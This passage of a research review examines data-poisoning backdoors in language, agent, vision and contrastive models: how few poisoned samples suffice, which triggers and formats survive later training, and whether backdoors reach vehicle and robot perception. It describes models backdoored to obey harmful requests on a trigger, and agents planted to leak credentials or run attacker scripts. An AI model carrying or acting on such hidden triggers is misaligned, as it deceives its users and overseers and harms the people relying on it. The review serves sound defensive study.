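A backdoor would also be harder to plant through a map than through an encyclopedia. One false road mislabels only one place, so to teach a model that a certain signal means "no road here", an attacker would need to make false edits at many places where a vehicle had recorded that signal.

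Volunteers upload roadside pictures to street-level photo collections such as Mapillary. They add new photographs instead of changing existing ones, so editors usually have no correct version to restore. Timing would matter less than it does for page edits, because a harmful picture could stay in the collection until somebody used it. But the contributor would not normally control the labels if the developer hired its own annotators. It is unclear how often such a picture would pass moderation and reach a training set.

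## Why a small fixed number of poisoned samples can be enough

An attacker who buys a few domains or times a few hundred page edits can place only a limited number of samples. Whether that is enough depends on how the number needed grows with the dataset. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker poisoning a language model controlled a fixed percentage of its training text, for example 0.1%. In a training run of 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. If success depended on the percentage, larger training sets would be harder to poison. Souly and colleagues tested whether it depends on the number of poisoned samples instead.

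### Seventy-two models and a gibberish backdoor

The researchers poisoned pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used 20 tokens per parameter for each size, as an influential 2022 study recommended, so the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount, so the smallest run used 6 billion tokens. They tested each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds each time, for a total of 72 models.

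Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, a short fixed string, and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from a large vocabulary. A model with this backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears and then produces gibberish. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, suggests in its summary that someone might put such a trigger on a website to make models useless when they retrieve the page. The researchers chose this behaviour mainly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests doesn't show at that stage, because a model that hasn't yet learned to refuse will obey anyway.

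Souly and colleagues measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher the less probable a text is. If a model gives the i-th of N tokens the probability p_i, the perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i). A model that chooses each token from 50 equally likely ones has a perplexity of 50. They had every model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was noticeably worse at that level.

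The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% of the 12 billion recommended for the smallest.

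The backdoor's strength varied between models. In Anthropic's charts, 250 documents raised the final perplexity of the 600-million-parameter model by about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the larger models. With 500 documents, all four sizes ended between about 355 and 460. Perplexity usually began to climb after a model had seen 100 to 250 poisoned documents, whatever the size of the dataset. Souly and colleagues tried no counts between 100 and 250, so fewer than 250 may be enough.

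In the main comparison, larger models also trained on more clean text, so the extra text might have weakened the attack while the extra parameters strengthened it. Souly and colleagues accept that model size may have contributed. When they kept model size the same and trained on half or double the usual amount of data, the backdoor again appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. However, those runs cover only a fourfold range of data, so they don't test a small model trained on far more text than is usual for its size.

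### Switching to German and obeying harmful requests

Gibberish is a crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also tested a more controlled one. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a published checkpoint halfway through its training. The poisoned text switched from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% and found that the attack success rate was similar at every rate once the model had seen the same number of poisoned samples.

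They also trained Pythia on batches made up entirely of poisoned text at three points, about 25%, 50% and 99% of the way through pretraining. Four batches were enough at each point, so a model already trained on four times as much clean text was no harder to poison. But each batch held 1,024 samples, so four batches came to over 4,000, far more than 250.

The best evidence that the amount of clean data makes little difference comes from fine-tuning, where the researchers could vary that amount without changing the model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful questions unless a trigger followed. The number of poisoned examples largely determined how often the attack succeeded, whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. One model, with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger and behaved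 correctly on all requests without it. It also behaved correctly on 93% of requests with a similar but incorrect trigger.

They ran the same kind of test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service. For the German backdoor, datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples all passed an 80% success rate somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They then searched for a formula that fitted these results and arrived at

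success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k),

where n is the size of the dataset and k the poisoning count. By this formula the required count grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, and going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only about five poisoned ones. The formula also puts the count needed for 80% success at about 32 to 37, below the 50 to 90 in the runs. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes in the data, or in the operations they allowed, would produce a different equation. The slow growth is therefore more believable than the exact numbers.

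Training settings had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model. Cutting it from 16 to 1 on the service's scale raised the number of poisoned examples needed to exceed 80% attack success from 20 to 90. An attacker who only contributes data can't choose this setting and usually won't know it.

### How the backdoor fades

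In most of these experiments, the training data included poisoned samples until the end of training. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia on only clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the attack success rate slowly declined from near 100% in every version. How quickly it declined depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Because they had only three versions to compare, they drew no conclusion about which mixture lasts longest.

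Fine-tuning on clean data was more effective. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. An attacker normally couldn't control the order, and developers usually shuffle their data.

A commercial language model also goes through further stages of training that teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Souly and colleagues tested only a simplified substitute for these stages, in which they trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia the training brought it almost to zero. This was an easy case for the defender, because the examples countered the exact behaviour the attacker had planted. A developer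 who didn't know what to look for would have to rely on general training to remove it.

### Training steps and larger models

Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data before an attack works, but they leave the question for further work. Each step adjusts the model to one batch of samples. When they put more poisoned samples in each batch, the model had to see more of them in total before the attack worked. This would make sense if the model could learn only a limited amount from each step, however many poisoned samples the batch held. In a large pretraining run, 250 scattered documents will mostly fall into different batches, giving nearly 250 poisoned steps. Adding clean text lengthens the gaps between those steps but doesn't remove any.

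The paper's other explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples. It cites an earlier study of poisoned fine-tuning that found larger models more susceptible. If this explanation is right, a larger model's ability to learn from rare examples could make up for the dilution of the poisoned samples.

Because the backdoor slowly fades, a fixed number of poisoned documents may not be enough at every corpus size. As the corpus grows, the clean stretches between those documents get longer, and at some size a model might forget more in each stretch than it learned from the last poisoned document. The runs of up to 260 billion tokens show no sign of this, but developers train their largest models on much more text.

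### How strong the trigger has to be

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyzes mathematically how strong a trigger must be at a given poisoning rate. A trigger's strength is the distance α by which it shifts an input, so a stronger trigger is easier to notice. In the paper's model, the training data form two bell-shaped clouds of points, one for each class. The attacker takes a share π of the points in one class, shifts each by α in a fixed direction, and relabels them as the other class.

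Their model computes

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

and chooses a class by the sign of f. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second squares the input's position along one direction, u, which serves as the model's only learned feature.

If the model's internal features stay fixed during training (no feature learning), the squared term drops out. The poisoned points tilt w by an amount proportional to πα, because they are a share π of the class and lie α away from the rest. A triggered input at test time is also α away in that direction, so the tilt changes f by an amount proportional to πα². To keep this change the same as π falls, the attacker has to increase α in proportion to π^(−1/2).

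With feature learning, u turns towards the trigger, and training gives the squared term a weight proportional to πα². Squaring the position of a triggered input contributes another α², so f changes by an amount proportional to πα⁴. As π falls, the attacker therefore has to increase α only in proportion to π^(−1/4). Seddik and Seddik assume for the proof that u aligns with the trigger as closely as possible. When they trained all parts of the model together, u's alignment reached between 0.6 and 0.95 of the maximum.

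Suppose an attacker has a fixed number of poisoned samples and the developer uses 20 times as much clean data, roughly the range that Souly and colleagues covered. The poisoning rate falls by a factor of 20. To compensate, the trigger must be √20, or about 4.5, times stronger without feature learning, and 20^(1/4), or about 2.1, times stronger with it. Even with feature learning, the theory therefore predicts that the number of samples needed is only nearly constant, because it can stay fixed only if the trigger roughly doubles in strength.

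Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism for the language-model result, but it matches that result only loosely. If the attacker leaves the trigger unchanged, πα⁴ stays constant only if π does, so the attacker needs 20 times as many poisoned samples. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger at every size, yet 250 documents still worked. The theory is consistent with this if the trigger was more than twice as strong as the smallest model required, but nobody has measured the strength of a text trigger in these terms.

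The supporting experiments also differ greatly from pretraining. Seddik and Seddik checked the two exponents on artificial points, some generated to match the average and spread of standard image datasets, with poisoning rates from 1% to 36%. The lowest rate is about 6,000 times the rate in the largest run of Souly and colleagues.

### Proofs for a single poisoned sample

A single poisoned sample is enough to backdoor some simple models. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves this for an attacker who has never seen the training data. Earlier one-sample proofs assumed that the attacker knew all of it.

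The attacker picks a random direction, which in a space with many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to every clean sample. The clean data therefore have little effect on what the model learns along that direction. The attacker adds one training sample in that direction with the desired label, and the model learns to associate the direction with the label. At test time, the attacker triggers the backdoor by adding a multiple of that sample to any input.

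For a linear classifier, the proof guarantees success with high probability if

r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

Here n is the number of training samples, R is the length of the longest clean input, and τ limits how closely any clean sample lines up with the chosen direction. C sets how strongly training penalizes errors relative to large model weights. For large n the right-hand side is close to nτR, so the guaranteed distance grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. One sample is still enough, but it becomes more extreme as the dataset grows.

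The condition does not depend on n if the clean data do not vary along the chosen direction at all, for example because a pixel is black in every training image. Then τ is zero and the condition becomes r > 1/√C. This may be the simplest illustration of how a fixed number of poisoned samples could be enough, because clean data that do not vary along the trigger's direction cannot dilute what the model learns about it. The closest equivalent in a language model is perhaps a string that never appears in clean text, although the fading under clean training suggests that the match is imperfect.

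The attacker still has to know the largest input length, the number of training samples, the model's design and output range, and the training method. For neural networks, the attacker must also know how quickly the output can change near the poisoned sample. The proof covers only networks with very wide layers and no bias terms, the constant offsets that most networks include. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a developer would notice the poisoned sample.

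In tests on seven small datasets, one-sample attacks made the model give every triggered test input the attacker's label. In one test, the model sorted 50,000 small CIFAR-10 photographs into vehicles and animals. The poisoned sample was no longer than the longest clean input, but the trigger added at test time was about four times that length. A camera probably could not record such an input, because camera pixel values have a fixed range.

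### The number changes with the behaviour

Follow-up studies have mostly confirmed that the number of poisoned samples matters, but they disagree about how many are needed. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) fine-tuned models on harmful questions that ended in a trigger word, each paired with the one-word answer "Sure". The data contained no harmful answers. After about 50 such examples, the models said "Sure" to nearly every triggered question. The Llama models often went on to give a harmful answer, while GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly stopped after "Sure". The threshold was about the same for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and for models with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

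An agent, a model that can run commands on a computer, proved much harder to poison. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to work normally until the system date reached 2026, then also run a hidden command that sent the user's credentials to the attacker. In 161 fine-tuning runs, they varied the number of poisoned conversations from 25 to 3,181 and benign ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if at least 90% of triggered requests activated it.

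No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations installed the backdoor, even when those conversations made up nearly half the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned conversations, but showed no steady trend when the runs were grouped by the share of poisoned data. This supports the claim that the number of poisoned samples matters rather than their share, but the number of benign conversations varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues.

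Near the threshold, four runs with the same data but different random seeds finished with almost identical training losses, yet their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A threshold such as 250 or 750 therefore represents a range of poisoning counts over which success becomes likely.

The share of poisoned data did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned conversations did not outnumber benign ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models ran the command on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned conversations were the majority, only 7 of 27 models met that threshold. An outsider is unlikely to supply more than half of a large dataset, so this limit matters mainly to an attacker who controls all of fine-tuning, as in *SilentCall*.

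The 750 to 1,000 examples required here are roughly ten times the 50 to 90 that taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. Recognising a date may be harder than recognising a rare string, and adding an exact command to otherwise correct work may be harder than changing language. The learning rates and fine-tuning methods may also have differed. Pallakonda and colleagues varied only the amounts of data and the random seed, so their runs can't show which of these factors explain the difference.

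### Backdoors planted in pretraining that survive later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied the question of later training, which Souly and colleagues had left open. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents with clean data in three stages: training on example conversations, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The planted behaviour was to download and run a script from an address the attacker controlled.

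At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the backdoor survived all three stages. The trigger was a type of file path that could occur naturally in a user's request. In the largest model, 92.7% of requests with this trigger produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. When the trigger was a rare string inserted into an unrelated task, the corresponding figure was 10.5%. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

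The wording of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Some imitated conversations in which the assistant ran the command. Others stated in ordinary prose, such as a technical note, that the trigger called for the command. With the file-path trigger, the prose documents produced the 92.7% success rate, and the imitation conversations only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues think the prose taught the model a fact it could apply in any format, while later training overwrote the imitated pattern.

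A rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times the number in the gibberish attack. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, with the rare-string trigger and a single run at each rate. The success rate fell from 20.0% to 0.8% with about 50,000 documents and was 1.4% with 2,500, a slight rise they attribute to noise. So a few thousand documents had a small effect that survived later training, but the attack was far weaker than the gibberish attack. These experiments can't show whether the effect depended on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data, because every model trained on the same amount of text.

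Hu and colleagues found that, with the corpus and the poison held constant, the success rate for the file-path trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the next and 92.7% in the largest. Souly and colleagues found little difference between sizes for backdoors that produce gibberish. If the rise continued, the largest commercial models would be more vulnerable still, but Hu and colleagues tested models only up to 4 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues up to 13 billion. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the finding that a fixed number of poisoned samples is enough will hold for larger models or more complex behaviours.

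Anthropic also argues that the finding helps attackers less than it might seem to, because their main difficulty is getting a particular page into the training data, and anyone who could guarantee that could simply make the page longer. But if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned training steps, a longer page would help only where the developer's software split it and spread the pieces across batches. An attacker who has to place each sample separately, as on Wikipedia, gains much more from a fixed count, because they could conceivably get 250 false passages into a snapshot but not 155,000.

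## Whether the fixed-number result holds for image models

Souly and colleagues worked only with text. For images, the question is whether a backdoor still forms when a developer adds more clean images but the number of poisoned ones stays fixed. Let N be the number of clean images and k the smallest number of poisoned images that gives the attacker, say, a 90% success rate. As N grows, k stays constant if only the number of poisoned images matters, and grows in proportion to N if only the poisoned share of the dataset matters. It could also grow more slowly than N.

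For web-scale datasets, it matters a lot whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned images or on their share of the dataset. Suppose 50 poisoned images are enough in a dataset of 50,000. In LAION-400M, the attacker would still need only 50 if success depends on the number, but 400,000 if it depends on the share.

### Why most vision experiments can't separate rate from count

Researchers usually pick one dataset and vary the poisoning rate. Because the dataset size stays fixed, the number of poisoned images rises in proportion to the rate, and the effects of the two can't be separated. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), for example, stamps a small white square on 5%, 10% or 20% of a dataset's images and retrains the model each time. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) studied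 published classifiers that had been poisoned at rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Some of those poisoned at 1% had attack success rates of only 40–70%, and the researchers remark that attacks at lower rates generally fail. But 1% of their datasets is 500 or 1,000 images, and the experiments don't show whether 500 images would be less effective in a larger dataset.

A few papers also report the number of poisoned images. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) reports that a classifier trained on the 50,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10 gave the attacker's answer on 91.8% of triggered images after 50 poisoned samples, and on 98.4% after 500. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) reports a success rate of 95.4% with 30 poisoned pictures among 4,921 photographs of faces. The 50 samples were 0.1% of the first dataset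 and the 30 pictures were 0.61% of the second, so by percentage the face classifier looks six times harder to poison, although it took fewer images.

Comparing papers this way is risky because the attacks differ in more than size. The CIFAR-10 experiment used a patch like the sticker in *BadNets*, but the attacker placed it on images near the boundary between classes instead of random ones. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, list 7% as the lowest rate at which a *BadNets* patch exceeds 90% success. In a set of 50,000, that would be 3,500 images, seventy times as many as in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

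Schwarzschild and colleagues varied the size of the dataset but kept the poisoning rate at 1%, going from 5 poisoned images among 500 to 500 among 50,000. If only the rate mattered, success would have stayed level, and if only the number of poisoned images mattered, it should have risen until it reached a ceiling. Some attacks became stronger with more data, but others became weaker, which fits neither rule.

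### Three hundred captioned images in three million

The best evidence for a fixed count in vision predates the language-model result. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) implanted a backdoor in a CLIP-style model by poisoning about 300 of three million image-caption pairs (0.01%). Each poisoned pair matched an image containing a small patch with a caption naming the attacker's chosen class.

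CLIP learns by contrastive training. At each step it compares the numerical description, or vector, of every image in a batch with that of every caption. Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, give the usual loss, which for an image with vector u_i and captions with vectors v_1, v_2 and so on is

loss = −log [ exp(u_i·v_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_i·v_j/τ) ].

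The constant τ controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The model reduces the loss by moving an image towards its own caption (the top of the fraction) and away from the other captions in the batch (the rest of the sum).

The poisoned pictures have only the patch and the subject of their captions in common, so a model that learns to associate the patch with the target class reduces its loss on all of them. Each poisoned pair also trains the model to separate the patch from every other caption in its batch. Clean images don't contain the patch, so adding more of them does little to dilute the false association, as in the one-sample proofs. When the model later classifies a picture, a patch in the picture makes the model more likely to choose the target's name. This plausibly explains why a few pairs are enough, though much of it would apply equally to an ordinary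 classifier.

Kuniyilh and Machacy say that contrastive models can be poisoned at much lower rates than supervised ones. The rates are lower, but 300 images is six times the number that worked on CIFAR-10. Contrastive models may seem more vulnerable partly because researchers train them on larger datasets.

Carlini and Terzis also tested the effect of dataset size. Training on more than three million pairs would have cost too much, so they removed clean pairs and kept the number of poisoned ones fixed. The attack success rate stayed almost constant. The only statistically significant change came with 75 poisoned images in sets of more than a million pairs. They concluded that, above some threshold number of poisoned images, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack. They also found larger models easier to poison, as Hu and colleagues later did for language models.

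This is the right design, and its result agrees with the one for text. However, the exception at 75 images suggests that the threshold may rise as the dataset grows. The researchers' largest dataset also had three million pairs, so their result doesn't cover the hundreds of millions or billions of images that developers now train backbones on.

The closest recent work is *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which poisons CLIP models through caption text. The researchers enlarged two image-caption datasets while keeping the poisoning rate fixed. Attack success rose quickly and then levelled off, which they take as support for the view that quantity matters. The result suggests that the rate alone doesn't determine success. But every larger dataset also contained more poison, so the experiment can't show that a fixed number would have kept working. For attacks on a single picture, success levelled off at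 35 poisoned samples per picture, far below the 1,000 that Carlini and colleagues used in their test on LAION-400M.

### Vision-language models and the 1% rate

Developers often fine-tune vision-language models, which describe pictures or answer questions about them, on a few thousand examples. Recent backdoor studies focus on this stage.

*BackdoorVLM* (2025) compares twelve attacks on two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. Each model made two passes over a mix of about 200 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, a poisoning rate of roughly 1%. An attack meant to make LLaVA refuse to answer worked in 100% of triggered cases when the trigger was a rare word. It never worked with a patch of 30 by 30 pixels, and it failed with a faint wave pattern over the whole image. The patch also failed to make the model add a malicious sentence to its answers. With 1,000 poisoned examples, or about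 5%, the patch succeeded 99.0% of the time for refusals and 98.3% for the added sentence. It was less reliable for behaviour that depends on what the picture shows, at 71.7% for calling a car a banana and 65.4% for describing every picture as the Mona Lisa.

At least one image trigger still worked at a low poisoning rate. With the same 200 examples, blending a faint cartoon picture into the whole photograph gave a 97.3% refusal rate on LLaVA, but only 64.3% on Qwen. The researchers attribute the difference from the patch to the larger area that the blended picture changes.

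Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, poisoned a much smaller fine-tuning set of 3,000 image-question-answer triples for LLaVA. At a rate of 0.1%, or three images, no attack produced a backdoor. At 1%, or 30 images, a patch gave 100% success, a blended picture 87.5% and an invisible trigger that varies from image to image 57.0%. Because 0.1% was only three images, the failure at that rate is weak evidence for a minimum poisoning percentage.

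| Source | Trigger | Training samples | Poisoned | Rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | patch in fixed position | 3,000 | 3 | 0.1% | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | patch in fixed position | 3,000 | 30 | 1% | 100% |
| *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* | camouflaged image | 4,921 | 30 | 0.61% | 95.4% |
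| *BackdoorVLM* | patch in random position | about 20,000 | 200 | 1% | 0% |
| *BackdoorVLM* | patch in random position | about 20,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 99.0% |
| *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* | patch | 50,000 | 50 | 0.1% | 91.8% |

Neither the number of poisoned images nor the poisoning rate explains these results. At a rate of 1%, 30 patched images worked on LLaVA in one study and 200 failed in another. The two studies trained different parts of the model. Zhang and colleagues also always put the patch in the upper left corner, whereas *BackdoorVLM* placed it at random. Position probably matters a good deal, since Carlini and Terzis found that 75 images with the patch in a fixed position worked as well as 300 with it placed at random. It would also matter for a sticker on a road sign, because an attacker can't control where the sign appears in a vehicle's camera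 image.

### What is different about images

Language models are usually trained on their pretraining text about once, but image models are often trained on the same pictures many times. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 captioned images and trained CLIP for ten passes, so the model was trained on poisoned images 15,000 times. In *BackdoorVLM*, the patch at the 1% rate succeeded more often over the first few passes, even though the number of poisoned images stayed at 200. The number of poisoned images therefore understates how often the model is trained on them. If the number of training steps is fixed, a larger dataset means fewer passes, so each poisoned image appears less often. A fixed number of poisoned images might then fail in a very large dataset, even if it would have worked with the same number of passes.

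Augmentation, the routine flipping and cropping of training images, can cut a small patch out of the picture. If the label is false, the model then trains on a mislabelled image with no trigger, which doesn't help the attacker. This rarely happens to a text trigger. Zhang and colleagues mirrored, shrank and rotated triggered images before showing them to a trained model, though they didn't test augmentation during training. The patch's success rate fell from 99.2% to 31.3% on one captioning dataset, but only from 100% to 82.8% on a question-answering one. Augmentation could also help an attacker by teaching the model to recognise the trigger at different sizes and angles.

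The size of the trigger matters too. The patch in *BackdoorVLM* covered 0.8% of the picture if it was applied at the resolution LLaVA-1.5 uses, 336 by 336 pixels. For diffusion models, which generate images, *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) also reports that trigger size has a dominant effect on how well a backdoor works. An attacker who can't add more images might therefore succeed with a larger trigger, though it would be easier to see.

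Classes make poisoning rates harder to compare. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) defines the "poison-rate" as the share of one class's images that the attacker replaces, and gives the share of the whole dataset separately. With ten equal classes, 10% of one class is 1% of the dataset, and with a hundred it is 0.1%. Replacing images also removes clean examples from the class, which an outsider who only adds images can't do. In unbalanced data, the same 100 images might be a tiny share of the car class but a large share of a rare class such as fire engines.

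*Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) tested 12,000 poisoned images in each of three versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with about 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 classes. As the dataset grew, the attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 91.8% and then to 47.3%. A simpler attack's success rate fell from almost 100% to 0.03% between the first two versions. The attack targeted every class at once, so the average number of poisoned images per class also fell, from six to three to two. The results are therefore compatible with a fixed number of poisoned images being needed for each association the attacker wants to teach.

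Clean-label attacks that alter only existing images of the target class, like the one in *Checkerboard* (2026), can't poison more images than that class contains. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images in each of its 100 classes, which limits such an attack to 1% of the data. Attackers who mislabel images or upload new ones would not face this limit. The fraction of the class that the *Checkerboard* attack needed varied between datasets.

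Mislabelling doesn't always need fewer images, though. In the list compiled by Feng and colleagues, the clean-label attack *Narcissus* needs a poisoning rate of only 0.05% to reach 90% success, against 7% for the mislabelled *BadNets* patch, because the *Narcissus* trigger is optimised. Rates across the list run from 10% down to 0.01% or less, the figure for the researchers' own attack. In a set of 50,000 images, that is a range from 5,000 images to five or fewer. The choice of trigger can thus change the requirement a thousandfold on the same dataset, so a comparison between datasets means little unless the trigger is the same.

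The theory in the same paper gives some reason to expect dataset size to matter after all. Feng and colleagues estimate how far k poisoned samples shift a model's parameters in one pass as

Δθ ≈ −(η/N) H⁻¹ Σ ∇ℓ,

where η is the step size, H describes the curvature of the loss on clean data, and the sum adds up the pulls of the poisoned samples. The sum grows with k, but the formula divides it by N. With k fixed, a larger dataset means a smaller shift, so this estimate follows the rate. It is an approximation for small changes to a model that has already learned its features, however, and a model that forms a new feature for the trigger may not obey it.

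### An experiment that would settle it

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have held the number of poisoned images fixed while enlarging the clean set for classifiers, detectors, image-text models or diffusion models, though one may exist in such a large literature. *ToxicTextCLIP* holds the poisoning rate fixed. The published results of *TEMPO-Diffusion* cover different trigger sizes and different numbers and positions of the images the attacker wants the model to produce.

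The experiment would not be hard to design, because it could follow the grid of poisoned and benign counts that Pallakonda and colleagues used for a text agent. An image version could combine 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 poisoned images with each of 10,000, 100,000 and one million clean ones. Four random seeds for each combination would make 72 training runs. The clean sets would need the same classes in the same proportions, and every run would need the same trigger, trigger placement and method of choosing images to poison.

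The researchers would then find k, the number of poisoned images needed for 90% success, at each dataset size N and fit k to a power of N. An exponent near zero would mean that success depends on the number of poisoned images, and an exponent near one would mean that it depends on their share of the dataset. With an exponent of a quarter, an attacker would need about three times as many poisoned images for a dataset 100 times larger, and could easily supply them.

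Researchers would have to run the test twice, once with the same number of passes through the data at every dataset size and once with the same number of training steps. If a fixed number of poisoned images worked only when the number of passes was equal, developers who make few passes over very large datasets would have some protection. Researchers would also have to compare each poisoned model with an otherwise identical model trained on clean data.

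A grid of that size would answer the question for classifiers, but web-trained backbones would need a larger one. Carlini and colleagues have trained a CLIP model on all of LAION-400M, so some research groups could do a single run at that scale. Adding a patch to 300 of its images, with captions naming one class, would extend the range of dataset sizes that Carlini and Terzis covered by a factor of more than a hundred.

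## How poisoned web images could reach a vehicle or robot perception model

Poisoned web images can affect a vehicle only if their effect survives several stages of training. One developer trains a backbone on web images and releases its weights. Another downloads the weights, adds the parts that draw boxes or choose movements, and fine-tunes the model on driving or robot recordings. The second developer usually can't search the web images for a trigger. According to *BackdoorIDS* (2026), which presents a method for detecting triggered inputs, access to the original pretraining data is often impractical for people using a third-party backbone. The backdoor therefore has to survive further training on clean data for a different task.

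### Driving and robot systems that start from web data

Several of the driving systems already described, such as *MOJITO* and *The Constant Eye*, start this way. *DriveZero* also trains on OpenDV, which is mostly YouTube driving videos.

Many robot developers start from a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) names RT-2, OpenVLA and the π series among the main examples. Their makers pretrain them on large, mixed datasets, and users then fine-tune them for particular tasks. Google DeepMind trained RT-2 on web images and text as well as robot recordings.

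*DriveZero* names its datasets, including LAION's public index, but Meta gives only the size and source of the private data pool it used for DINOv3. These are all research systems, so they don't show which backbone a commercial vehicle uses or how much its maker retrained it.

*Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways for an attacker to get a backdoor into a backbone. A dishonest maker can train it in, a third party can alter a clean backbone and upload it to a site such as Hugging Face, and a data supplier can poison somebody else's pretraining set. Only the data supplier is in a position similar to that of a stranger who controls a few web images. In most experiments on whether backdoors survive fine-tuning, the attacker alters the weights directly, which allows much stronger attacks than poisoning the data does.

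### Passing a frozen backbone to a detector

The best evidence on detectors comes from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*. They poisoned ImageNet with seven published attacks, mostly at rates between 0.1% and 10%, and trained image classifiers on it. They then froze each classifier's backbone, attached the remaining parts of a standard object detector, and trained only those parts on clean images.

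Before the backbones were transferred to detectors, the attacks made the classifiers label 82% to 99.99% of triggered images as bananas. In the detectors, an attack counted as successful if a false banana box appeared around the trigger. No attack succeeded on more than 9.4% of images, and most succeeded on less than 2%. The success rate of a patch like the one in *BadNets* fell from 99.99% to 0.03%, even with 10% of the training images poisoned. The backbone's weights had not changed, so the backdoor was presumably still there, but it rarely made the detector draw the false box.

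A backdoor's transfer from one classifier to another is poor evidence that it will reach a detector. Liu and colleagues tested BadEncoder, an attack on backbones trained without labels, and its success rate was 73.7% for classification but 0.4% for detection. The common claim that backdoors in contrastive models persist across later tasks and fine-tuning, which Kuniyilh and Machacy make, therefore looks too broad.

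### Why a caption does not become a box

A classifier gives one answer for a whole picture, while a typical detector predicts, for each of many regions, the class, whether the region is background, and the position of a box. The developer trains the parts that make these predictions on clean examples, so they never learn to associate the trigger with a class. A trigger will produce a box labeled "banana" only if the backbone's features for the small area around the trigger already resemble its features for a real banana.

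Liu and colleagues argue that in ordinary poisoning, a classifier learns to connect the false label with the trigger and its surroundings together, so its link to the trigger alone is weak. They also think detectors rely on different features from classifiers and tend to ignore a pattern that mattered only for classification.

A poisoned caption probably affects a detector's output even less. In CLIP, the caption affects the description of the whole picture, and that description may change more than the descriptions of individual regions. A developer who uses only the image half of CLIP also trains the detector with its own list of classes, which may not include the one the attacker chose. Poisoned captions should have more effect on vision-language models, which still connect images with words after fine-tuning.

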